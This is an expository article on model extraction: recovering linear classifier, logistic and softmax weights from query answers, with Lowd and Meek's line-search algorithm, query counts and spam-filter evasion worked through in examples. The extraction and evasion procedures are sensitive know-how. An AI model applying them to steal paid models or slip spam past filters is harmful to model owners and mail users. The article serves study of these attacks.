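# Recovering linear classifiers, logistic regression and softmax models from query access

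## Linear models, queries and what it means to recover a model

A linear classifier adds up the weighted features of an input and outputs yes or no depending on how the total compares with a threshold. Spam filters, credit scorecards and medical risk scores often take this form. The owner of such a model may keep its weights secret but let outsiders send it inputs and see its outputs, as a company does when it sells predictions over the internet. Model extraction means building a copy of the model from those outputs. Linear models are the easiest to extract because someone who can choose the inputs freely can often work out the weights exactly, or as precisely as they like, with few queries.

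People want a copy of a model for several reasons. A customer who pays for each prediction can stop paying once a copy runs on their own machine, as Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, a study of commercial prediction services. A spammer can search a copy of a spam filter for messages that the filter lets through. A copy may also leak information about the people whose records were used to train the model.

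### The models

Write x = (x₁, …, x_d) for the d features of an input, such as word counts in an email or the income and age of a loan applicant. A linear classifier has one weight for each feature, collected in a vector w, and a bias b. It answers yes when

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b > 0.

The inputs for which the sum is zero form the decision boundary. With two features it is a line, with three a plane, and in general a hyperplane. Learning theorists call the classifier a halfspace because it outputs yes on one side of the boundary and no on the other. Some papers put the bias on the other side of the inequality. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), an early study of how spammers could probe filters, uses w·x > T, where T = −b.

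For example, a model with three features could have weights w = (2, −1, 0.5) and bias b = −1. For the input (1, 0, 2) the total is 2 − 0 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the answer is yes. For (1, 2, 1) it is 2 − 2 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the answer is no.

Logistic regression uses the same sum but turns it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)).

A total of zero gives p = 0.5, and p approaches 1 for large positive totals and 0 for large negative ones. The example model, read as a logistic regression, gives the two inputs probabilities of 0.881 and 0.378. The log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), equal w·x + b, so anyone who sees p can compute the total. A lender who refuses applicants at a cut-off other than 0.5, say a 10 per cent risk of default, still has a linear classifier. Moving the cut-off only changes the bias, as Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) note in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual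 Queries*.

Softmax regression extends this to c classes. Each class k has its own weight vector w_k and bias b_k, and its probability is

p_k = e^(w_k·x + b_k) / (e^(w₁·x + b₁) + … + e^(w_c·x + b_c)).

The model therefore contains c(d + 1) numbers, against d + 1 for logistic regression.

In spam filtering, the features are typically words, and each weight measures how strongly a word indicates spam. Many filters in 2005 were naive Bayes models, which Lowd and Meek describe as a special class of linear classifier. In lending, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes logistic regression as the industry's preferred technique, though often too simple to capture complex patterns. Classical scorecards are still widely deployed and acceptable to regulators, according to *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026). They usually predict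 a default, such as a payment more than 90 days late within a fixed period. Tramèr and colleagues found that logistic regression is also widely used in medicine. Otto and colleagues explain that banks favour models a person can read partly because supervisors want documentation and explanations. Such simple models also have few unknown numbers for an outsider to find.

### What a service returns

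A useful service returns at least a label, which is either yes or no or the name of the predicted class. Many services also return a confidence score, the probability the model gives to a class, and a softmax model can return the probabilities of all c classes.

According to *Linear Learner Algorithm*, the documentation for Amazon's cloud tool for training linear models, a two-class model returns a label and a single score, while a model with more classes returns a label and one score per class. One sample response in AWS's *Linear learner response formats* gives four classes the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. These scores are probabilities under the default settings, but not if the model's owner chose hinge loss, the training objective of a support vector machine. Confidence scores were already common in 2016, when four of the five services that Tramèr and colleagues reviewed returned them.

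How much a query reveals about the weights depends on the type of answer. A label gives an inequality, w·x + b > 0 or its opposite, which rules out part of the space of possible weights, while a logistic probability gives an equation in w and b.

### Membership queries and the student who asks them

In a membership query, the learner constructs an input and receives only its label. The name comes from learning theory, where the inputs labeled "yes" form a set and the learner asks whether a given input belongs to it.

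The idea goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*. Valiant wanted to know how a machine could acquire a program for recognising a concept without anyone writing it. A routine named EXAMPLES gives the learner random positive examples of the concept, and another, ORACLE, reports whether the concept holds for an input the learner chooses. Valiant suggested that the oracle might be a human expert, a database of past observations or some deduction system. The learner has to use this information to produce, in polynomial time and with high probability, a rule that gives no false positives and misses only a small share of the true cases.

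Valiant's 1984 paper is usually credited with "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in which the learner sees random positive and negative examples and may err in both directions. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, point out that Valiant's own model was different and work out what a learner can achieve in it. For linear classifiers with two or more real-valued features, no learner can meet Valiant's standard from positive examples alone. A learner that can also ask membership queries can meet it, using a number of examples and queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features, d. Yes/no features are harder, because a halfspace can cut off a single corner of the cube of possible inputs, and a learner that must never wrongly say yes may have to search for that corner among 2^d of them.

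Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, sorted the questions a learner might ask into six types and compared their power. In one poker example, the concept is the set of pairs of hands in which the first beats the second, and a membership query asks whether a specific pair is in that set. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete rule and is told either that it is correct or a case where it fails. Prediction services don't answer equivalence queries, but Angluin showed that random checks can replace them if the learner gives up certainty. A rule that disagrees with the target on more than one input in a hundred has less than a 1 per cent chance of passing 459 random checks. An attacker can test a finished copy of a model in the same way.

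Angluin had in mind an expert system questioning instructors who want it to succeed. Lowd and Meek kept the queries, but their learner is a spammer and the answers come from the spam filter. Little in the mathematics has to change, since it depends on the answers being correct and not on anyone's goodwill. Lowd and Meek's algorithm recovers the weights from labels alone, by locating points on the decision boundary. The 2016 attack by Tramèr and colleagues instead uses probabilities to set up equations and solves them for the weights.

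### What the answers determine

No method can recover more than the answers contain, and labels leave one thing out. Multiply w and b by the same positive number and every total keeps its sign. A model with weights (4, −2, 1) and bias −2 therefore gives the same label as the example model on every input, and no quantity of membership queries will tell them apart. (A negative factor keeps the boundary but swaps yes and no.)

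With real-valued features, labels determine the weights and bias except for their scale, because two classifiers that agree everywhere share a boundary, and a hyperplane determines its coefficients up to a common factor. Labels therefore fix d of the d + 1 parameters, and a convention has to fix the last. Lowd and Meek set one non-zero weight to 1 or −1. Doing this to the first weight of the example model gives weights (1, −0.5, 0.25) and bias −0.5. This rescaling doesn't change the filter's decisions, so the original scale isn't needed to predict them.

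Probabilities determine the missing factor. The doubled model gives the two sample inputs probabilities of 0.982 and 0.269, where the original gives 0.881 and 0.378. The boundary is the same, but confidence rises faster with distance from it. In a logistic model, each probability gives the exact value of w·x + b at a known x, so enough of them determine w and b uniquely.

Softmax models have an ambiguity of their own. Add one vector v to every class's weight vector, and one constant a to every bias. Each exponential in the formula then grows by the same factor, e^(v·x + a), which cancels between numerator and denominator. Only differences between classes affect the output, as the log-ratio of two probabilities makes plain:

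ln(p_i / p_j) = (w_i − w_j)·x + (b_i − b_j).

The probabilities can determine only (c − 1)(d + 1) of the model's c(d + 1) numbers. With two classes, that leaves d + 1, and the model reduces to logistic regression with w = w₁ − w₂. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *Softmax regression* work through this case. The example model can be written as a two-class softmax model in many ways, all giving the same probabilities on every input. One version gives "yes" the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −1, and sets all of the numbers for "no" to zero. Another gives "yes" the weights (1, −0.5, 0.25) and bias −0.5, and gives "no" the same numbers with the signs reversed.

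An attacker can set one class's weights to zero and recover the other classes' weights relative to it. The owner's weights may well be different, because training often penalizes large weights, which selects one of the equivalent versions, but this difference doesn't affect any prediction. If the service returns only the winning class, the weights are ambiguous in scale as well as shift.

### Exact and approximate copies

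Because of these ambiguities, it makes sense to judge a copy by the function it computes rather than by its weights. Here, extraction is exact when the copy gives the same answer as the original on every input. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, call this "functionally equivalent" extraction and reserve "exact" for identical weights, which they consider unattainable for many neural networks. In such a network, one can reorder the neurons, or scale up what goes into a neuron and scale down what comes out, without changing any output. Even when both sets of weights are known, deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard in general. For two linear classifiers with real-valued features, one can decide this by rescaling both to the same convention and checking whether their parameters match.

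Extraction is approximate when the copy agrees with the original on most inputs. The level of agreement depends on which inputs are tested, and Tramèr and colleagues measure disagreement in two ways. Test error is the share of realistic inputs, similar to the owner's training data, on which the two models disagree. Uniform error is the share of disagreement on inputs drawn uniformly from the whole feature space, which they estimate with 10,000 random points.

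A copy can match the original model on test data but not on other inputs. Suppose someone copies the example model but misses the third weight, ending up with weights (2, −1, 0) and bias −1. If the third feature is always zero in real data, the test error is zero. But the copy mislabels about 6 per cent of inputs when all three features are spread evenly between −1 and 1. A customer who wants free predictions on ordinary cases may not care about these errors, but a spammer has more reason to, because spammers look for unusual inputs that get past a filter.

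Neither measure depends on whether the original model is correct. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish fidelity, which is agreement with the original model, from accuracy, which is agreement with the true labels. A faithful copy reproduces the original's mistakes, so correcting some of them may make a copy more accurate but less faithful.

### The attacker's assumed position

The simplest results assume that the attacker knows the type of model and its features, and can submit any input. Lowd and Meek called the freedom to query arbitrary feature vectors an idealisation. In their spam example, the attacker can guess that the filter uses words as features but may not know which ones.

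Each part of the assumption can fail for a deployed system. Tramèr and colleagues allow for attackers who do not know the model type. They also distinguish direct queries, where the attacker supplies the feature vector, from indirect queries, where the attacker supplies a raw input, such as an email, and the service computes the features by a method it may not disclose. For example, builders of credit scorecards usually sort variables such as income and age into bins and replace each bin with a number that reflects its default risk. The model is linear in those numbers, but an applicant enters only the raw income and never sees them.

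The assumption that any input can be submitted can also fail. Otto and colleagues take the input space to be all real vectors, so a query can be placed arbitrarily close to the boundary. Word counts in an email, however, must be whole numbers. Angluin described a version of this problem in 1988, using X-rays of possible tumours as an example. A learning program may determine exactly which features to query and still be unable to produce an image that has them.

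## Recovering the weights from yes/no answers: Lowd and Meek, 2005

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between two players who know everything about each other. One trains a naive Bayes filter, and the other rewrites spam to get past it. The model assigns a cost to each change, because a message that strays too far from the original sales pitch stops selling. The spammer looks for the "minimum cost camouflage", the version with the lowest total cost that the filter accepts, and sends it if the benefit of getting through exceeds that cost.

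In a naive Bayes filter, a word's weight reflects how much more common the word is in spam than in legitimate mail. A spammer who has the weights can work out how to disguise a message without sending any test messages. If the spammer can only add words, and all words are equally easy to add, the spammer adds the words with the lowest weights until the message's total falls below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues tried this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a linguistics mailing list, allowing 20 added words per message. The filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the changes and all 481 afterwards. A second filter, designed to account for such changes, missed 93.

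These results depend on the spammer knowing every parameter of the filter. Dalvi and colleagues thought this unlikely in practice and left the case of incomplete information to future work. A year later, Lowd and Meek studied a spammer who knows none of the weights but can send messages to a test account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks.

### The spammer's problem

Lowd and Meek named the task "adversarial classifier reverse engineering" (ACRE). The spammer has an ideal message x*, the one that makes the best sales pitch, and pays for every departure from it. Under a linear cost function, an input x costs

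a₁|x₁ − x*₁| + … + a_d|x_d − x*_d|,

where a_i > 0 is the price of changing feature i by one unit. Removing the product's name, for example, would cost more than removing most other words. The spammer also starts with one positive example, which the filter labels "yes" (spam), and one negative example, which it labels "no". Most spammers can easily find both. The task is to find the cheapest input with the label "no", using membership queries.

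A method counts as efficient if the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the two examples. If the lowest-cost input is too hard to find, the spammer may accept one whose cost is at most k times the minimum.

This is evasion, and it can be much easier than extraction. If every message has the same cost, the negative example already solves the problem and the spammer needs no queries. Evasion can also be infeasible. Suppose a filter on d yes/no features accepts exactly two messages, and the spammer has the one with the higher cost. The filter's other answers give no clue to the lower-cost one, so the spammer has to search for it among 2^d possible messages. With real-valued inputs, a linear classifier can't have an isolated exception like this, because it gives everything on one side of the boundary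 the same label. For these classifiers, Lowd and Meek solved the evasion problem by extracting the weights first.

### The algorithm for real-valued features

If we start at any input x and change only feature i, the total w·x + b changes at the constant rate w_i, so the label flips exactly once along that line, or never if w_i is zero. The distance from x to the flip is |w·x + b| / |w_i|. If the flip for one feature is half as far from x as the flip for another, the first feature's weight is twice as large in absolute value.

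To use this, the attacker first needs a feature whose weight is not zero. Lowd and Meek start from the positive example and change its features, one at a time, to their values in the negative example, querying after each change. The label must flip at some point, and the feature changed last must have a non-zero weight. The two inputs on either side of the flip differ only in that feature, so its weight is positive if the "yes" input has the larger value and negative otherwise. This takes at most d queries.

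Take the example model from the previous section, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −1. The attacker knows that (1, 0, 0) gets a "yes" and (0, 0, 0) a "no". These inputs differ only in x₁, so x₁ has a positive weight and no query is necessary. The attacker sets w₁ = 1 to fix the scale and measures everything else against it. (From the examples (1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 1), the label would flip when x₂ changed from 0 to 2. The attacker would then use x₂ as the reference, with weight −1.)

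The attacker then runs a line search along x₁ between 0 and 1, which converges to the boundary at x₁ = 0.5. This makes the bias −0.5 in the attacker's units.

The boundary is a poor place to measure from, because the distance to it is zero along every feature. The attacker therefore moves one unit away, on the "no" side, to (−0.5, 0, 0). Since w₁ = 1, the total there is −1 in the attacker's units (−2 in the owner's). The attacker now knows the total for this input, even though the labels never reveal a total directly.

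From this point the attacker runs a line search along each of the other features. Changing x₂ flips the label at x₂ = −2. This change must have added 1 to the total, so w₂ × (−2) = 1 and w₂ = −0.5. Changing x₃ instead flips the label at x₃ = 4, which gives w₃ = 0.25. In general, if the label flips after a step of t_i along feature i, then w_i = 1/t_i. The copy has weights (1, −0.5, 0.25) and bias −0.5, which are the owner's weights and bias divided by two.

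### How many queries it takes

A line search only narrows the boundary down to an interval, so the estimated weights carry a small error. By Theorem 5.1 of Lowd and Meek, an attacker with one positive and one negative example can estimate every weight to within a factor of 1 + ε using polynomially many queries. The attacker locates the first boundary point to within ε/4, which makes the total at the measuring point slightly uncertain, and then measures each step to within a factor of 1 + ε/4. The combined error is at most a factor of (1 + ε/4)², which is less than 1 + ε for any ε below 8.

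If a feature has zero weight, changing it never flips the label, so the search would never end. The attacker therefore needs a lower bound δ on the ratio between any two non-zero weights. If δ = 0.01, no non-zero weight is less than a hundredth of the reference weight, and a step of 1/δ = 100 in the right direction should flip the label. The attacker first tries +100 and −100 and records a zero if both give the same answer. Otherwise, the attacker doubles the step until the label flips, then repeatedly halves the interval to locate the flip.

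For the example model, with 1 per cent precision and δ = 0.01, the count is as follows.

| Stage | Queries made | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary along x₁ | nine halvings of the interval from 0 to 1 | 9 |
| Weight of x₂ | +100 and −100; then −1, −2 and −4; then nine halvings between −2 and −4 | 14 |
| Weight of x₃ | +100 and −100; then 1, 2, 4 and 8; then nine halvings between 4 and 8 | 15 |
| Total | | 38 |

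Getting the weights to one part in a million instead of one part in a hundred takes only 13 more halvings in each of the three searches, which raises the total from 38 queries to 77.

Adding features increases the number of queries more than adding precision does, because each feature needs its own search. A model with 1,000 features of roughly similar weight would take about 15,000 queries at 1 per cent precision, plus up to 1,000 to find the reference feature. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, put the total on the order of L × d, where L is the number of steps in one search and d is the number of features. L grows only logarithmically with precision, while the total grows in proportion to d. On the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested in 2016, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries on average.

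### When the weights become exact

The choice of δ matters most for features with little influence. Suppose a feature's weight is a thousandth of the reference weight and the attacker has assumed δ = 0.01. Steps of 100 in either direction leave the label unchanged, so the attacker records a zero. The copy will then be wrong on some inputs where that feature is very large. With a smaller δ, the attacker would find the weight after a few more doublings, but an attacker who knows nothing about the model can't be sure that any δ is small enough.

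An attacker who knows how many digits the owner used to write the model down can, however, recover the exact weights, up to scale. Lowd and Meek assume that each parameter is a string of digits and write size(c) for the length of the whole classifier. No parameter can then be larger than 2^size(c), and no non-zero parameter can be smaller than 2^−size(c). Setting both ε and δ to 2^(−2·size(c)) is enough for exact recovery.

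The attacker can recover the weights exactly because numbers of limited length can form only a limited set of ratios. For example, if all the weights are whole numbers no larger than 1,000, two different ratios between them differ by at least one part in a million, so a slightly finer search leaves a single candidate. The necessary ε is tiny, but the number of halvings depends on its logarithm and so grows only in proportion to size(c), which is also why the definition of efficiency refers to the length of the classifier. An owner could force the attacker to make more queries by using very long numbers, but doubling the length only roughly doubles the number of queries.

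### Using the weights to get past the filter

To get the ideal message through, the spammer has to bring its total down to zero. Changing feature i by one unit can lower the total by |w_i| and costs a_i, so the reduction per unit of cost is |w_i|/a_i. If the spammer changes several features, the overall reduction per unit of cost is an average of their ratios, which can't exceed the largest one. The lowest-cost plan therefore changes only the feature with the largest ratio.

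Suppose the ideal message is (1, 0, 2), for which the example model gives a total of 2. If all changes cost the same, x₁ has the best ratio. Lowering it by 1, at a cost of 1, brings the total to zero, which counts as a "no". Using x₂ alone would cost 2, and x₃ alone would cost 4. If changes to x₁ cost four times as much as changes to the others, x₂ becomes the best choice, still at a cost of 2, while x₁ or x₃ alone would cost 4.

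It follows that, for linear classifiers with continuous features and linear costs, the spammer can always find an accepted message that costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum, using polynomially many queries (Lowd and Meek, Theorem 5.2). The spammer learns the weights to within a factor of 1 + ε/4, picks the feature with the best estimated ratio, and runs one more line search from the ideal message along that feature. A small error in the weights can make the spammer pick the wrong feature only if that feature's ratio is almost as good as the best.

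For this purpose the spammer doesn't need to know δ. Feature i can only be a better choice than the reference feature f if |w_i|/|w_f| is larger than a_i/a_f. The spammer sets every a_i, so the spammer can use the smallest ratio between any two of them in place of δ. If a weight is too small to detect at that setting, its feature could not have been the best choice.

Even so, measuring every weight is unnecessary if only the best feature matters. Nelson and colleagues search directly for the message closest to the ideal one that gets through the filter. The spammer picks a distance C and tests messages that far from the ideal message, changing one feature at a time in each direction. If the filter blocks all of these messages, it must also block every mixture of them, because the set of messages a linear classifier blocks is convex, so C is too small. If one message gets through, C is enough,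 and the spammer can drop every direction in which the filter still blocked a message at that distance. The spammer repeats this with distances between the known limits to approach the minimum.

A refined version of this search needs on the order of L + √L × d queries, compared with L × d for the method that recovers all the weights. The saving is modest at low precision. If the starting limits on the cost differ by a factor of 1,000, 1 per cent precision means L = 10, and the worst-case bound that Nelson and colleagues prove is about 9 queries per direction instead of 10. At a precision of one part in a million, it is about 11 instead of 23.

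More importantly, their search also works on nonlinear filters, as long as the blocked region is convex. Learning the whole boundary of such a region can take a number of queries exponential in d. For linear filters, the weights are still useful if the penalties for changing features vary from one message to the next, since the best feature to change then varies too.

### Models that are linear only in places

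The algorithm works only for two classes separated by a flat boundary. With three or more classes, the boundary consists of pieces of several hyperplanes, and Tramèr and colleagues found that the method no longer applies.

They did suggest a way to extend it to some curved boundaries. A support vector machine with a polynomial kernel is linear in products and powers of the original features, so an attacker could treat these as the features and search along them. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) objects that such a query may not correspond to any real input, a problem that Tramèr and colleagues did not address. The objection has merit, because the 2005 algorithm changes one feature at a time and nobody can change x while holding x² fixed.

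Neural networks with ReLU units turned out to be easier to extract. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces. Close to almost any boundary point, the network behaves like a linear classifier. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this to extract small networks from labels alone. They find a boundary point by line search, change one feature to move off the boundary, and then search for the change in each other feature that returns to it. The ratios of these changes give the local weights, and local weights from many pieces give a system of equations for the network's parameters. Chen and colleagues describe Lowd and Meek's methods as different from theirs and don't compare them in depth, but for a purely linear model the two calculations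 are equivalent.

Their experiments also show that greater precision takes few extra queries. On a network with 2,048 inputs and four hidden units, tightening the line searches from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁴ took about 14 per cent more queries and made the largest error in any parameter about 160 times smaller. Adding hidden units increases the number of queries far more, since it grows roughly as d × 2ⁿ × log(1/ε) for n hidden units. Although the networks had up to 100,000 parameters, none had more than four hidden units. With n = 0, the formula gives the growth rate for a linear model.

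Later attacks on networks keep this step. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the attacker moves slightly off the boundary, measures the step back along each axis, and takes the reciprocals of these steps as the local weights, again using w_i = 1/t_i. The attack in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) also begins with a binary search between two inputs with different labels, then recovers the direction of the local boundary.

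### What the attacker has to assume

The algorithm treats every answer as correct. After one wrong label, a line search continues in the wrong half of the interval and never returns to the right one. If a filter gives a wrong answer one time in ten, a search of nine halvings has a 39 per cent chance of being error-free, and the full run of 38 queries has less than a 2 per cent chance. Lowd and Meek left noisy classifiers as an open question.

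Asking each question many times and taking the majority answer overcomes simple noise. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* proves that this works whenever the chance of a wrong label is below one half on every input, and that it multiplies the number of queries by only a logarithmic factor. If one answer in ten is wrong and a 1 per cent risk of failure is acceptable, the formula gives about 100 repeats of each query, or about 3,900 queries for the example model. This is a generous estimate, but that many queries is still practical. Repetition doesn't help if the service always returns the same wrong answer to the same input.

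A filter that changes is harder to attack. Lowd and Meek asked whether knowledge of today's filter would still be useful tomorrow, and Nelson and colleagues assume that the filter stays fixed. If the owner retrains it halfway through 15,000 queries, the attacker will have measured some weights against the old boundary and others against the new one.

The attacker also has to know the features. If an unknown feature has the same value in every query, its contribution becomes part of the bias, and the error doesn't show up in the answers. For instance, if the attacker of the example model doesn't know about x₃ and it equals 2 in every query, they get a two-feature copy with weights (1, −0.5) and bias 0. This copy is right whenever x₃ = 2, but on (0.25, 0, 0) it returns "yes" where the original returns "no". In their spam experiments, Lowd and Meek gave the attacker at most 23,000 guessable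 words, while the filter had almost 290,000 features.

Knowing the features doesn't help an attacker who can't set them. Tramèr and colleagues note that the attacker cannot run line searches over the features when queries are indirect, meaning that the service computes the features itself. Nelson and colleagues point out that it is difficult in general for a spammer limited to real emails to find one with a given set of feature values.

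Finally, the algorithm assumes every feature can take any real value. The worked example used x₁ = −0.5, x₂ = −2 and x₃ = 4, and tested values as large as 100. Limits alone are easy to get around, provided the boundary runs through the permitted region. If every feature must stay between −1 and 1, the attacker can step 0.01 away from the boundary instead of 1, to (0.49, 0, 0). The label then flips at x₂ = −0.02 and x₃ = 0.04, and the ratios of the steps give the same weights as before. The attacker has to locate the first boundary point more precisely, which takes seven more halvings.

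Whole-number features are a more serious restriction, because the attacker can't halve the interval between neighbouring values. If the label flips when a word count goes from 3 to 4, the step is between 3 and 4, and the weight is between a quarter and a third of the total at the starting point. Many spam filters record only whether a word is present, so each feature allows only one change, which often doesn't flip the label.

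## Yes/no features: where the weights stay hidden but the filter can still be evaded

Line searches no longer work when each feature can change in only one way. The change either flips the label or doesn't, so the attacker learns one bit instead of measuring the weight.

If each feature in the example model, with weights (2, −1, 0.5) and bias −1, can only be 0 or 1, there are eight possible inputs. The model answers "yes" to (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and "no" to the other five. Replacing the third weight with any other number above 0 and up to 1 would leave all eight labels the same, so an attacker who has queried every possible input still can't tell which weight the owner used.

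But an exact copy only has to give the same answers, and eight queries are enough for that here. With 20 features there are 1,048,576 inputs, and with the 23,000 guessable words in Lowd and Meek's spam experiments, the number of inputs has more than 6,900 digits. An attacker therefore needs to copy the filter without querying every input, which is impossible in the worst case.

### Whether a feature matters at all

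The attacker needs two inputs that differ in only one feature and get different labels to learn even the sign of that feature's weight from labels. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness. With real-valued features, a large enough change to any feature with a non-zero weight produces one. With yes/no features, the attacker first has to find suitable values for all the other features, because a word with a small weight changes the label only when the rest of the message is already close to the threshold.

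Theorem 5.3 of Lowd and Meek states that deciding whether a feature has a sign witness is NP-complete. The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, if the list is 3, 5 and 9 and the target is 14, the corresponding filter has three features with those numbers as weights and a fourth with weight 0.5, and it answers "yes" when the total exceeds 14. The first three features always contribute a whole number, so the fourth can change the answer only if they contribute exactly 14. This happens when only the second and third of them are present, because the total is then 14 without the fourth feature ("no") and 14.5 with it ("yes").

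If the target and the threshold are both 13 instead, no selection of 3, 5 and 9 adds up to the target. The nearest totals are 12 and 14, and adding the fourth feature's 0.5 doesn't take either across the threshold, so that feature never affects an answer even though its weight is non-zero.

A method that could always tell whether a feature matters would therefore solve every subset-sum problem, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that. The problem is hard even though the weights in this construction are known. The difficulty does depend on the weights having many digits, because a computer can solve subset sum for small numbers by tabulating the possible totals. The theorem concerns computing time, so it leaves open whether an attacker with unlimited computing power could tell which features matter with few queries.

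### One exception among 184,756

A counting argument settles that point without any assumption about computing power. Consider a filter with an even number of features, d, that answers "yes" when more than half of them are present. For d = 20, the filter can give every feature a weight of 20 and answer "yes" when the total exceeds 200, so eleven features are enough and ten are not. Raising the weights of any ten features to 21 and the threshold to 209 changes the label of only one input. The input with exactly those ten features now totals 210 and becomes a "yes". Any other input with ten features contains at most nine of the chosen ones, so it totals at most 209 and stays a "no". Inputs with eleven or more features still total at least 220, and inputs with nine or fewer total at most 189, so their labels stay the same.

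There are 184,756 ways to pick ten features out of 20, and each gives an altered filter that differs from the original only on the input with those ten features. A query with ten features can rule out at most one altered filter, and any other query rules out none. If the filter is the original, an attacker must make all 184,756 queries to be certain. An attacker who stops after 1,000 has about a 0.5% chance of having found the input where the filters differ, if there is one. For d features, the number of altered filters is the binomial coefficient C(d, d/2), which grows almost as fast as 2^d and reaches about 10²⁹ for 100 features.

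The published version of this argument uses "essential" points. An input is essential for a linear classifier if changing that input's label alone gives another linear classifier. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, proves that any set of labelled examples that singles out a classifier must contain all of its essential points, and that these points are enough to single it out. The theory goes back to *On Exact Specification by Examples* (Anthony, Brightwell and colleagues, 1992), which showed that each classifier has exactly one smallest such set. *Linear read-once and related Boolean functions* (2018) proves that a "no" input is essential exactly when some hyperplane that separates the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs passes through it. For the filter above, the single hyperplane x₁ + … + x₂₀ = 10 passes through all 184,756 inputs.

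Some simpler filters are even harder to identify exactly. Suppose a filter blocks a message exactly when one particular word is present. For any message without that word, the owner could have given the other words small weights that push this one message over the threshold and no other. Small weights can also let through any single message that contains the word. The attacker must therefore query all 2^d inputs to be certain. Anthony lists the 14 linear classifiers on two yes/no features, and those that depend on a single feature need all four inputs.

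Most linear classifiers have far fewer essential points. Anthony shows that the average is at most 2d, or 40 for 20 features, and the minimum is d + 1. But these figures assume a teacher who knows the classifier and picks the examples, which an attacker has to find. A filter that answers "yes" to only one combination of 20 features has 21 essential points, that combination and the 20 that differ from it in one feature, yet an attacker who doesn't know the combination may have to try about a million inputs. Lowd and Meek point out that an attacker who has one positive example can change its features one at a time and learn the rule in d queries.

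Knowing the range of the weights can also reduce the number of queries needed. *Learning Boolean Halfspaces with Small Weights from Membership Queries* (Abasi, Abdi and Bshouty, 2014) gives an algorithm for the case where every weight is a whole number from 0 to t. It recovers the classifier with d^O(t) queries, which is polynomial in d for a fixed t. An attacker who knew that all weights were 0 or 1 could rule out the 184,756 altered filters immediately, because each of them needs two different non-zero weights. This advantage disappears when weights can be negative. Abasi and colleagues cite a proof that recovering a classifier with weights of −1, 0 and 1 requires close to 2^d queries. Spam filters do have negative weights, because some words are more common in legitimate mail than in spam.

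### Copies that are almost right

These bounds apply only to exact copies. The original 20-feature filter and any of its altered versions agree on all but one of 1,048,576 inputs, and few attackers would care which one they had. A short list of averages contains enough information for an approximate copy.

Here +1 stands for "present" and "yes", and −1 for "absent" and "no". The Chow parameters of a classifier are its average answer over all 2^d inputs and, for each feature, the average of the answer multiplied by that feature's value. They carry the same information as a count of how many inputs get a "yes" and how many of those contain each feature. The example model answers "yes" to three inputs. All three contain the first feature, one contains the second and two contain the third, so the Chow parameters are −0.25, 0.75, −0.25 and 0.25.

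C.-K. Chow proved in 1961 that these d + 1 numbers identify a linear classifier among all functions with yes/no features and answers, as De, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2012) recount in *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem*. There are 256 such functions of three features, and only the example model has the counts above.

To prove this, suppose some other function has the same counts. The sum of w·x + b over its "yes" inputs equals the sum over the linear classifier's "yes" inputs, because the sum depends only on the counts. Now remove the inputs that both functions label "yes". The two leftover groups are equal in size and have equal sums. But every input left over from the linear classifier has a positive total, and every input left over from the other function has a total of zero or less. This is possible only if both groups are empty, so the two functions are the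 same.

An attacker can estimate all the averages from one set of random queries. With 10,000 queries, each estimate has a standard error of at most 0.01, however many features there are. This is consistent with the counting argument because the averages for the original 20-feature filter and an altered version differ by about two parts in a million. Detecting that gap by random sampling would take hundreds of billions of queries, far more than it would take to query every input.

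Chow's proof gives no method for finding the weights. Engineers tried heuristics in the 1960s, and voting theorists later took up the same problem because a voter's Chow parameter measures that voter's influence on the outcome. According to De and colleagues, the first efficient algorithm with a proven guarantee came in 2011, and its running time grew doubly exponentially as the permitted error ε shrank. Their own algorithm takes time about d² × (1/ε)^O(log²(1/ε)). It builds a linear function, clipped between −1 and 1, whose averages are close to the target's, and then converts it into a linear classifier. They also prove that a classifier whose averages are close to the target's must agree with the target on most inputs, so estimates of the averages are enough. *Degree-d Chow Parameters Robustly Determine Degree-d PTFs* (2018) extends the approach to classifiers that compare a polynomial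 in the features with a threshold.

"Most inputs" here refers to uniform error. A random combination of dictionary words contains about half the dictionary, so a copy that is accurate on such inputs may still misclassify many of the short messages a spammer wants to send.

### Evading the filter without its weights

Lowd and Meek found a way for the spammer to work directly on a real message. They assume that every change to the ideal spam message is equally undesirable, so the spammer wants a message that differs from it in as few words as possible. The spammer starts from a legitimate message that the filter accepts. This message may differ from the ideal spam in hundreds of words, and the spammer reduces that number by trial and error.

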